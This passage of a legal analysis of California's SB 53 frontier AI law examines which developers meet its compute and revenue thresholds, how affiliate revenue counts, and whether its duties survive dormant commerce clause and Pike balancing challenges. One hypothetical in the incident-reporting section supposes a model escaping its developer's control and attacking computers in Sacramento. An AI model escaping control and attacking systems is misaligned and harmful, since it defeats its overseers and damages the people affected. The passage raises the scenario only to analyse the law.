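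Other models were already near the compute threshold in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that training used 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it labels the Opus figure speculative. It also found that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the details needed to estimate compute, so the largest training run is probably much larger than the largest known one.

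Brookings also names Microsoft, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among the five to eight companies it says the law already covers. This conflicts with its claim about compute. Revenue alone does not bring a company under SB 53, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, which means it has trained or started training a frontier model. If no company had done so, the law would not have covered any.

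### Ten developers against the two thresholds

The compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates or results of the formula above. Revenue figures come from annual accounts for listed companies and from press reports for most others. A developer's 2025 revenue determines whether it meets the revenue threshold in 2026. Some of the revenue figures are for earlier years, but none of those is close enough to $500 million for the difference to change the result.

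| Developer | Headquarters | Largest known training run | Group revenue | Status under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Undisclosed; none above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list | $282 billion, year to June 2025 | Large frontier developer if it has trained or begun a frontier model |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Undisclosed; none above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list | $717 billion, 2025 | Same as Microsoft |
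| xAI | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 (estimated) | More than $15 billion, SpaceX, 2025 (press reports) | Large frontier developer |
| Mistral | Paris | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 (estimated); later runs undisclosed | Below $500 million, 2025 (estimated) | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen2.5-72B, 7.9 × 10^24; later runs undisclosed | $137 billion, year to March 2025 | No known frontier model; large if it trains one |
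| ByteDance | Beijing | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 (estimated); a much larger run reported | About $155 billion, 2024 (press reports) | Possibly a large frontier developer already |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Undisclosed; none above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list | $92 billion, 2024 | No known frontier model; large if it trains one |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 before later training (calculated) | Undisclosed | Not a frontier developer on published figures |
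| Moonshot | Beijing | Kimi K3, undisclosed; 2.5 × 10^25 if it used 40 trillion tokens | Recurring revenue above $200 million a year, 2026 (reported) | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Z.ai | Beijing | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 (low-precision estimate) | About $43 million, 2024 | Probably not a frontier developer |

xAI is the clearest case, but it is barely an outside developer. Its parent has its headquarters in Texas, but xAI itself grew as a company in Palo Alto. Microsoft and Amazon are better tests of SB 53's reach into other states, though it is uncertain whether they meet the thresholds. Selling access to other companies' frontier models doesn't make them frontier developers, but both also train their own models. Epoch AI's list dates mostly from mid-2025, and either company has had the money and chips to pass 10^26 operations since then, but only the companies can say whether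 they have.

ByteDance is the Chinese developer most likely to be covered. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was in the early stages of training a model with about 10 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. The report relied on unnamed sources. According to Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI*, Reuters couldn't verify it, and ByteDance had not settled the model's final size.

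Whether that model would pass the threshold depends on how many of its parameters are active, which nobody has reported. If the active share matched Kimi K3's, about 370 billion parameters would be active, and training on 45 trillion tokens would be enough to reach 10^26 operations. Training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, would use about 7 × 10^25. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so ByteDance would be covered from the first day of the run if it planned to exceed that amount, even if it later stopped early. California authorities would ordinarily have no way to see that plan.

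Even then, ByteDance might have very few duties under SB 53 if each duty depends on conduct in California, as the local-conduct reading holds. The Next Web noted that China has considered restricting overseas access to its best models. If ByteDance kept the new model inside China, it would meet the definition of a large frontier developer but would not have deployed the model in California.

Mistral, the only European company in the table, may pass the $500 million revenue threshold in 2026. Its chief executive put annualized revenue at just over $400 million early that year, up from about $20 million a year before, which implies that actual revenue for 2025 was well below the threshold. If Mistral passes $500 million in 2026 and has also trained a frontier model or begun training one, it would be a large frontier developer from January 2027.

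### Whose revenue counts

SB 53 adds the revenue of all of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a developer with little revenue can still meet the threshold. SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total because SpaceX owns xAI. It probably counted before the merger too, because Musk controlled both companies and companies under common control are affiliates.

DeepSeek is a less obvious example. Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and then used the fund's money to found DeepSeek. SB 53 counts High-Flyer's revenue toward DeepSeek's total as long as Liang controls both, even if High-Flyer, which people often call DeepSeek's parent, doesn't own the laboratory.

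The revenue that counts is what High-Flyer earns, not the money it manages for investors. A fund that manages $8 billion and charges 1% a year plus 20% of its investors' gains would earn $80 million from the fixed fee, and a return of about 27% would take its total past $500 million. Press reports in early 2026 put High-Flyer's assets at about $10 billion and its average return for 2025 above 50%. If it charges ordinary fees, it may well have passed the threshold in 2025, even though DeepSeek, which gives away its model weights and charges little for access, earned far less. High-Flyer could fall below the threshold again in a year of poor returns, so DeepSeek's legal duties over AI safety could depend on how the Chinese stock market performed.

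DeepSeek has no duties under SB 53 while its training compute stays at a tenth of the threshold, regardless of High-Flyer's revenue. The law counts affiliates' revenue toward the revenue threshold, but it doesn't count their training runs toward the compute threshold. If DeepSeek did train a frontier model, it would have duties as the developer, and High-Flyer's fees would only determine which ones applied.

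It is harder to tell whether a minority shareholder controls a company, because SB 53 doesn't define "control." California's Corporations Code generally defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies. The state's privacy act requires more than half the votes, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence over management. A court could use either definition, and neither depends only on the size of a shareholding.

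Alibaba, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it held about 36% of Moonshot, though later investors have probably reduced that share. Fortune names both Alibaba and Tencent among the startup's backers. A 36% stake in a founder-run company would not ordinarily amount to control, and two large investors don't jointly control a company just because their stakes add up to a majority. The Attorney General would need something more, such as a right to appoint most of the directors or an agreement among shareholders to vote together.

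Moonshot's dependence on Alibaba's chips gives Alibaba influence, but a supplier can have great influence over a customer without directing its management. The argument for control would be stronger if the supply contract let Alibaba decide which models Moonshot trained. If Alibaba controlled Moonshot, $137 billion of Alibaba's revenue would count toward Moonshot's total, and Moonshot would become a large frontier developer on the first day of a frontier training run. Otherwise, only the revenue of Moonshot and any other affiliates would count.

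### Frontier developers too small to penalize

Section 22757.15's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Moonshot could become the first prominent foreign company to meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that the company has discussed plans for Kimi K4, a model significantly larger than K3. If K4 had 250 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained it on 70 trillion tokens, training would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the compute threshold.

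Moonshot would then have a frontier developer's basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. But it would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for violating them if it and its affiliates together had less than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company like Moonshot can afford, because money from investors isn't revenue. Fortune reported that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million. SB 53's threshold is based on revenue a company has already received, whereas annual recurring revenue usually projects its current subscription income over a year. A startup could therefore advertise $600 million in recurring revenue in December and still be under the threshold the following January.

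SB 53 requires smaller companies with frontier models to disclose basic information but doesn't expose them to fines of up to $1 million per violation. This is more likely a compromise than a result of the legislature's wish, stated in the findings that GovBuddy reproduces, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with a frontier model isn't behind the frontier, whatever its revenue, and the legislature would have had little reason to give these companies duties if it wanted to leave them alone.

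The Attorney General might try to fill the gap with California's unfair competition law, which treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice and allows injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By its terms, SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law, and its rule that only the Attorney General may sue applies just to the penalty in section 22757.15. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue directly under it.

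A small developer would argue that the legislature chose which companies to penalize and that a general statute shouldn't undo that choice. *Rose* weakens this argument because the court required more than the lack of a remedy in the borrowed law to block an unfair competition claim. The Attorney General could plausibly bring such a claim, but the sums are small, and *Sullivan* limits how far the unfair competition law reaches outside California.

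Employees have a stronger remedy because they can sue over retaliation even if the developer has no revenue. This right could help a safety researcher who worked for Moonshot from San Francisco, but it wouldn't help the public learn about a dangerous incident that no employee disclosed.

### What outside developers have published

SB 53 does not create a public register of the developers it covers. Large developers confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the only public record of compliance is what each company posts on its own website.

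Some outside developers had safety frameworks before the law existed. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish one. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a risk management framework that August. xAI also has a newer "frontier artificial intelligence framework" dated 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The timing and the title, which closely matches the statute's term, suggest that xAI wrote it with SB 53 in mind.

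It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has published a framework or transparency report that cites SB 53. Based on the compute figures above, ByteDance is the only one likely to need either document soon. DeepSeek's report on V4 has chapters on the model's design, training and performance but none on catastrophic risk. This doesn't break California's rules, because V4 used a tenth of the threshold compute and so isn't a frontier model.

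Searching a developer's documents for the law's name would be an unreliable test of compliance, because a framework must cover ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the use of outside evaluators, but need not cite the statute. The transparency report can be part of a model card, which developers often publish with a new model. A developer below the revenue threshold might meet the reporting duty with a card on its own website that gives a contact address and basic facts about the model, so a Chinese company could comply with that duty without having heard of SB 53.

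### The yearly review of the definitions

The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are due by 1 January 2027. Under SB 53, these definitions are meant to cover, respectively, models at the frontier, developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "well-resourced" frontier developers. Singer and colleagues consider the choice of which companies to cover one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

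The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a developer. For a model with open weights, they can check the parameter count, which is one of the two inputs to the compute formula. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) took the design of Kimi K3 from the files Moonshot released, including its 2.8 trillion parameters and the 104 billion active for each token. The files don't include the other input, the number of training tokens. For a closed model from ByteDance or Microsoft, outsiders may have neither number, and they can't observe how much compute the company "intends to use". The revenue test is easy to check for Tencent, which publishes accounts, and nearly impossible to check for DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

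California could lower the compute threshold to the European Union's 10^25. By Epoch AI's estimates, this would add ByteDance, Mistral and Z.ai. Kimi K3 would qualify if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens, about as many as it used for the much smaller K2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below that threshold without counting reinforcement learning, so it would probably qualify too. A lower threshold would therefore do more than any existing provision to bring foreign laboratories under SB 53's definitions, but many of the added models would be some way behind the frontier.

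Growth in computing, however, is likely to bring more models over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with that many models or keep raising the threshold. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 to keep pace with the leading developers, it might exclude Chinese developers just as their models passed 10^26. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, it would eventually cover them.

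Changing the revenue test would do more to narrow the penalty gap. The department could recommend counting money raised from investors, or annual spending on computing, as evidence that a developer is well-resourced. Moonshot's $2 billion funding round would meet a $500 million fundraising threshold. Spending on computing is closer to what the law is about. Z.ai and MiniMax have shown that companies can disclose it, but they did so to sell shares, and a private laboratory abroad would not have that reason to report its spending to California.

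## Whether SB 53 unconstitutionally controls conduct in other states

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which meet or may meet SB 53's thresholds, are based in other US states. If California tried to penalize one of them, the company could argue that the Constitution doesn't let one state govern what happens in another. That argument would probably fail against the duty to publish a report on a model offered to Californians, but it has a much better chance against the duty to tell California how a company uses its models in its own offices outside the state. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

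### The origin of the dormant commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". The clause doesn't explicitly limit the states, but courts have inferred a limit from it. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The inference rests on how states treated each other before the Constitution. New York, for example, charged ships passing through its waters for entry and clearance, as Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). The framers gave Congress power over trade partly to end such practices. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), a dispute over New York's steamboat monopoly, Chief Justice John Marshall suggested that this power might belong to Congress alone. He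 decided the case on another ground, but later courts used his suggestion as a reason to strike down state laws.

The modern doctrine forbids states from discriminating against outsiders. It also limits a state's direct control of commerce wholly outside its borders, though judges now disagree about how far that limit goes. Under a separate test, Pike balancing, courts weigh the burden an even-handed law places on interstate commerce against its local benefits.

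### Discrimination against outsiders

A state discriminates when it favors its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. New Jersey once closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii gave a tax break to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. The Supreme Court ruled against both states. The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina used both examples in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047.

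SB 53 does not distinguish between in-state and out-of-state developers, so a developer in Austin has the same duties as one in San Francisco with the same compute and revenue. David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that a law regulating only out-of-state AI developers would almost certainly be unconstitutional, while one that treated all developers alike would pass the test for discrimination against out-of-state businesses.

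A law can also discriminate through its effects. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) suspect that some AI safety laws protect large local companies because startups in other states are less able to afford the paperwork. Both write for Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the question through its investments. Their concern does not apply well to SB 53, because a small competitor in Texas has lighter duties than OpenAI and faces no civil penalty.

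California is also home to most of the leading AI companies, so the law's costs fall heavily on local businesses with influence in Sacramento. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), a case about a ban on plastic milk containers, the Supreme Court treated the presence of major in-state businesses harmed by the law as a safeguard against abuse. These businesses will fight a bad law in the legislature, and their opposition also benefits outsiders. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, opposed SB 53.

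Even a law that burdened only out-of-state companies could survive. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers and refiners running gas stations in the state, although Maryland had no producers or refiners of its own. Out-of-state companies that neither produced nor refined oil could compete on equal terms. A challenge to SB 53 as protectionist would therefore almost certainly fail.

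### From milk prices to pork

The rule against states controlling commerce in other states began with *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935). New York had set a minimum price that dealers must pay farmers for milk, and it banned the sale of milk that a dealer had bought for less in another state. Seelig, a New York dealer, bought its milk in Vermont, and the Supreme Court held that New York could not "project its legislation" into Vermont by regulating prices there. The law also shielded New York's farmers from cheaper competition, and for decades afterward it was unclear whether the Court had objected to this protectionism or to the law's reach into other states.

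In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. Anyone who offered to buy the shares of a company with certain ties to Illinois had to register the offer with the state, disclose information about it and wait 20 days. Officials could block an offer they considered unfair. MITE, a Connecticut company, wanted to buy a Chicago manufacturer, and the law would have stopped it from buying shares even from people in other states. A majority of the Court held that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits. Four justices added that Illinois was directly regulating transactions wholly outside its borders.

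That second idea won a majority in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut made brewers promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states, which in practice restricted what they could charge in Massachusetts. The Court struck the law down and said broadly that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". It told judges to consider a law's practical effect and what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

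Taken literally, that principle would threaten many ordinary state laws. Pork producers tried to use it against California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. California imports almost all its pork, according to Justia's summary of the case, so most of the cost of compliance would fall on companies elsewhere. The producers asked the courts to strike down, almost automatically, any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states.

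In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices refused to adopt an automatic rule against state laws that control conduct in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read *Baldwin* and *Healy* as cases about states that tied local prices to prices elsewhere in order to protect their own businesses. He warned against treating broad phrases in old opinions as if they were a statute. He reasoned that in a national market, many valid state laws influence what companies do elsewhere, and an automatic rule would endanger them all.

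The Supreme Court kept the ban on discrimination and the ban on tying local prices to prices in other states. At least one appeals court has read the price ban more broadly. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that limited the prices drug makers charged wholesalers, because those sales took place outside Minnesota. SB 53 sets no prices, so neither reading of the price ban applies to it.

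### The footnote on territorial limits

Proposition 12 regulates sales in California, so the Court in *Ross* didn't have to decide what happens when a state directly regulates conduct somewhere else. It dealt with that possibility mainly in a footnote about *Edgar*, where it described the Illinois law as one that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. The Court suggested that such a law might test "the territorial limits of state authority" under the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers", rather than under the dormant commerce clause.

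It is unclear which provision of the Constitution stops a state from controlling conduct in other states. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, raised this question. William Jay, another lawyer on the Andreessen Horowitz panel, pointed to the due process clause, which bars a state from punishing someone for conduct it has no valid connection with. His example was an Idaho law that fined a Virginian for drinking a pint in England. In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Frazier lists several other clauses, including the one that requires states to respect each other's laws and judgments, but concedes that scholars and courts haven't agreed on the source.

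Congress can permit a state law that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. But it can't permit a state to violate due process, so if the limit on California's reach comes from due process, a federal statute endorsing SB 53 wouldn't remove it.

*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for an industry group, describes what *Ross* leaves open. A law isn't invalid merely because it has effects elsewhere, but a law that ties prices across state lines is still invalid. The memo finds little certainty between those two points. A state law that directly regulates conduct elsewhere may be unconstitutional, especially if the conduct has no significant effect inside the state, but nobody knows how large an in-state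 effect is enough.

Mezzina illustrated the distinction with a hypothetical version of the pork law that made it illegal to raise pigs in small enclosures if the meat later reached California. Farmers would have had to do much the same things as under the real law, but the state would be regulating the farm in Iowa instead of the sale in Los Angeles. He thought that version would raise serious constitutional questions.

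SB 53's text goes further than Mezzina's altered pork law, because most of its duties don't depend on any sale or release in California. Allon Kedem, the panel's third lawyer, expected courts to read a state law that doesn't specify an in-state connection as covering only products sold, used or deployed inside the state. The local-conduct reading would limit SB 53 in much the same way, leaving a constitutional problem only where a duty can't easily be tied to something in California.

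### Two Californian laws that failed in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has already struck down part of a California law for regulating sales outside the state. The Resale Royalty Act required the seller of a work of art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists and their heirs sued auction houses for unpaid royalties, and in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) an enlarged panel of the court held that California couldn't regulate a sale in another state just because the seller lived in California. The court gave the example of a Californian who buys a sculpture in New York from a North Dakota artist, keeps it in a New York apartment and sells it to a friend there.

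In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), California officials insisted that a waste company follow the state's rules for destroying medical waste from California even after shipping it to Kentucky and Indiana, where other methods were legal. The Ninth Circuit held that this was probably unconstitutional because the treatment took place outside California, and it upheld an order stopping the officials.

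Both decisions relied on the broad language of *Healy* that *Ross* later cut back, but their results probably still stand. An ordinary Ninth Circuit panel must follow the court's earlier decisions unless a Supreme Court ruling is clearly irreconcilable with them. *Ross* upheld a law about sales inside California and left open whether a state may directly regulate activity elsewhere. These decisions struck down that kind of direct regulation, as applied to a sale in New York and a disposal plant in Kentucky.

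There is a decent argument that the art and waste cases would come out differently today if any real connection to the regulating state satisfies the Constitution. The *Ross* footnote was about people with no such connection, but the art sellers lived in California and the waste company collected its waste there. Still, that reading seems too generous to California. A connection to a person or product doesn't always justify regulating everything the person does or everything that happens to the product, and the Court did not have to decide otherwise in *Ross*.

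Under these cases, a few Californian customers or an office in San Francisco may not justify applying SB 53 to a company's work in Texas. Arnold & Porter and Kedem both made the same point about companies that merely do business or have employees in a state. The usual suggestion for repairing SB 53 is to add a "doing business in California" clause. That would therefore clarify whom the statute covers, but individual duties could still be unconstitutional.

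The choice of court could also matter, because the Attorney General would normally sue for SB 53's penalty in a California state court, where Ninth Circuit decisions are persuasive but not binding. A developer that wanted to rely on *Sam Francis* would do better to sue first in federal court to block enforcement.

### The argument that California is setting national rules

The constitutional case against SB 53 starts from the fact that a developer in another state trains its model there, and its staff there decide which risks to test for and when the model is safe enough to release. Perault and Ramaswamy made this objection to New York's RAISE Act, which they said would force a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety practices that people outside New York had chosen and carried out. They also objected to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that, like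 SB 53, has no territorial limit, because it could reach a developer in Washington state that never did business in California.

The premise is factually correct, but it isn't enough to support Perault and Ramaswamy's argument. Farmers in Iowa decided how to house their pigs, but the state could still set conditions for selling their pork in California. Kedem explained the result by asking which act breaks the law. A farmer who used small enclosures broke no California rule until somebody sold the meat in California. Similarly, the location of a developer's safety team doesn't matter if the developer violates SB 53 by offering Californians a model without the required report, but it matters a great deal if the violation involves no offer in California.

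In his testimony, Frazier adds a second premise, that AI is harder to divide by state than pork. He says "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from a model trained to meet another's. Training takes months and costs too much to repeat 50 times, so any change a developer makes to a model for California will also affect users elsewhere. He argues that *Ross* doesn't protect laws with that effect, because Proposition 12 didn't alter the nature of the product or make farmers change their whole operation.

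An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, gives the main reply. It begins with *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, an early internet case in which a federal judge struck down New York's restrictions on adult material online. Publishers then couldn't tell which state a reader was in, so obeying New York's law meant changing what the whole country saw. Online services can now locate users and vary what they offer by location. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law and recognized how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports the essay's point about technology more than its point about commerce.

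*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* similarly argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably tell which state a user is in. This test works well for a chatbot or paid access to a model, which a developer can withhold from users in California, but badly for open weights, because a notice excluding Californians would do little to stop them from downloading the files.

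Neither side's account of the technology fits SB 53 exactly. The Harvard essay shows that developers can control access by state, but this doesn't address Frazier's point about training. Frazier's point, in turn, is about laws that dictate how developers train their models, which SB 53 doesn't do. A developer can publish a framework that describes what it already does and leave the model unchanged. The framework will cover the same model in Ohio and in California, but the only thing Ohioans necessarily receive because of California is a document they can read. Frazier himself told the subcommittee that states should be able to "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts".

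Critics conclude from these premises that California is making rules for the country. Frazier objects to what he calls a "savior complex" among state legislators, and quotes the sponsor of New York's act, who hoped it would protect people throughout the world. He argues that legislators who talk this way admit they are trying to govern people who can't vote for them.

If "making rules for the country" means greatly influencing national companies, the Supreme Court already allowed it in *Ross*. A legislator's global ambition is also not enough to invalidate a law that protects local people. SB 53's findings are mainly about California, and an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people could kill Californians. The objection is stronger when California orders a company to do something with no necessary link to the state's market or residents.

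Jay found a more concrete problem in some of the new AI laws, which may require a company to complete one state's paperwork before releasing a model anywhere. He called this "the camel's nose into the tent". It resembles *Edgar*, where a company had to satisfy Illinois before buying shares from people in other states. Read literally, SB 53 would require a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a model only in Texas. But California doesn't review the report, impose a waiting period or require approval, and the local-conduct reading would avoid the problem.

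Courts applying *Healy* consider what would happen if other states copied a law. That is no longer hypothetical for SB 53, since the New York and Illinois laws have the same main elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But reporting to one state doesn't stop a developer from reporting to another. The constitutional case against SB 53 would be stronger if no single model or framework could meet two states' requirements.

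### Which duties could reach a developer in Texas

Suppose that a large developer trains a model in Austin and sells access to it in California. The transparency report requirement is the easy one to defend, because California can attach conditions to sales in California, and this condition requires only information about the product. Much of that information comes from work in Texas, just as a Los Angeles shop selling pork needed information from Iowa about how the pigs were housed.

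SB 53's ban on false statements is easy to defend when a company directs the statements at Californians, since states have long punished companies based elsewhere for deceiving state residents. The ban would be harder to defend if applied to an untrue remark at a private meeting in Dallas, unless the company repeated the remark to people in California.

The duty to publish a safety framework is nearly as secure for a model on sale in California, because customers there depend on the practices that the framework describes. The duty to comply with the framework is less secure. Suppose a company promises in its framework that no employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's involvement, and an engineer in Austin does so. California could seek a civil penalty for a breach of internal procedure in Texas. The company would argue that California was policing how work is done at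 a facility in another state, as in *Daniels Sharpsmart*.

The Attorney General has a good argument when the broken promise concerns a model that Californians use. A published promise is part of what the company tells its customers, and a state may require sellers to keep their promises. The argument is weaker than in an ordinary deception case because California forced the company to make the promise, although the company chose the wording and the law doesn't require any particular rule about copying weights. A court would probably uphold the penalty if the breach made the model sold in California less safe, but might not if the breach concerned a research model kept in Austin.

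Whether California can require an incident report depends more on where the incident does harm. *Ross* expressed concern about states regulating conduct elsewhere that was not meant to harm people in the regulating state and did not harm them. That concern hardly applies when a model escapes its developer's control in Austin and attacks computers in Sacramento, and California has an obvious reason to want prompt notice. It has much less reason to demand a report on an accident that injures only people in Texas and involves a model that the company doesn't offer in California. The accident might reveal a danger that other models share, but if that were enough, every state could demand reports on every dangerous industry in the country.

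The duty to summarize risks from internal use is the hardest for California to defend. If the Austin company uses an unreleased model to write code for its own researchers, no sale, customer or user is in California, and the summary covers work done in Texas.

California could argue that it requires only a summary and doesn't tell the company how to use the model. It could add that catastrophic risk crosses state lines, since an uncontrolled model in Austin can reach a Californian power grid in seconds. On Arnold & Porter's reading of *Ross*, significant effects inside a state may justify a law that reaches outside it, which gives that argument some support. But SB 53 applies whether or not the risk has any particular connection to California. As the law is written, a company that did all its internal work in another state would have a better than even chance of winning a challenge. A requirement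 limited to models that the company also offers in California, or to risks that particularly threaten people there, would be easier to defend.

### The climate disclosure cases

The closest comparison to reach the courts is a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies to disclose their emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. Both apply to American companies that do business in California and, like SB 53, require information about operations that may be almost entirely in other states. California was the first state to require such climate disclosures, according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

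The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, that federal law overrode them, and that California was regulating emissions and burdening commerce beyond its borders. On 3 February 2025, federal district judge Otis D. Wright II in Los Angeles dismissed the extraterritoriality claim against both laws (*Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, 2025).

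The judge found that the claim against SB 253 came too early, so he didn't decide whether it was right. He did consider the claim against SB 261, and found that the law neither discriminated against interstate commerce nor burdened it enough to be unconstitutional, as Mintz (2026) reported. He left the groups free to bring the claim again.

The ruling on SB 261 is the best support California has for the reporting duties in SB 53, including the summaries of internal use. SB 261 can require a Texas company to report on climate risks to its whole business because it does business in California, and one federal judge saw no constitutional defect in that. But the decision doesn't bind other judges, and SB 261 applies only to companies that do business in California, while SB 53's text would also cover a developer with no business there. When a model is sold in California, though, SB 53's reporting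 duties concern a product that Californians are buying, which is a closer connection to the state than a company's climate risks elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit's latest decision in the litigation did not address this question. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel considered only the business groups' First Amendment claims when it ruled on their request for a temporary block, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that all of SB 261 was probably unconstitutional, as was SB 253's requirement, due to start in 2027, to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties.

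The first emissions reports were due the next day. The district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on third parties. If it can't, the court could strike down the entire law. The groups and the state had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing by a larger panel, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The Supreme Court could also take the case. None of this is a final judgment on either law.

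Although the panel didn't discuss state borders, its reasoning could help a developer in Texas. The judges accepted compelled disclosure of facts about a company's own operations, but objected to SB 261 because it made companies predict uncertain events and express judgments on a politically contested subject. SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, but also assessments that involve prediction, such as whether the model might help someone build a biological weapon. California could reply that such an assessment concerns the safety of the company's own product and is closer to a product warning than to a statement about climate policy. If that reply failed, the First Amendment would protect developers in California as much as those in other states.

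## Whether the burden on interstate commerce outweighs the benefit

A developer in another state could also argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce more than it benefits California. Courts would apply the Pike balancing test, and the claim would probably fail because the act mostly requires documents that the largest developers already produce. No one appears to have brought such a claim. Opponents of state AI laws have sued several times since December 2025, but over other laws and mostly on free speech and equal protection grounds.

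### The test and the votes behind it

*Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) concerned Bruce Church, a fruit company that grew cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to Blythe, California, for packing. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know the high-quality melons were from there. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

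The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company. It held that an even-handed law serving a legitimate local interest stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". "Putative" means supposed, so a state can rely on what a law could plausibly achieve. "Clearly" favors the state in a close case. How much burden courts will tolerate also depends on the kind of interest at stake and on whether the state could protect it equally well with less effect on other states.

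The pork producers in *Ross* made a *Pike* claim alongside their argument about extraterritoriality. They alleged that California's rules would raise the cost of producing a pig by 9.2%. They lost five to four, and the five justices in the majority did not agree on why.

| Justices | Willing to weigh the costs against the benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
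| Barrett | No, because dollars can't be compared with a moral interest in animal welfare | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes, but only after a challenger shows a substantial burden | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices accepted that judges may weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and five thought the alleged burden was substantial, but only four held both views. They would have sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to do the weighing.

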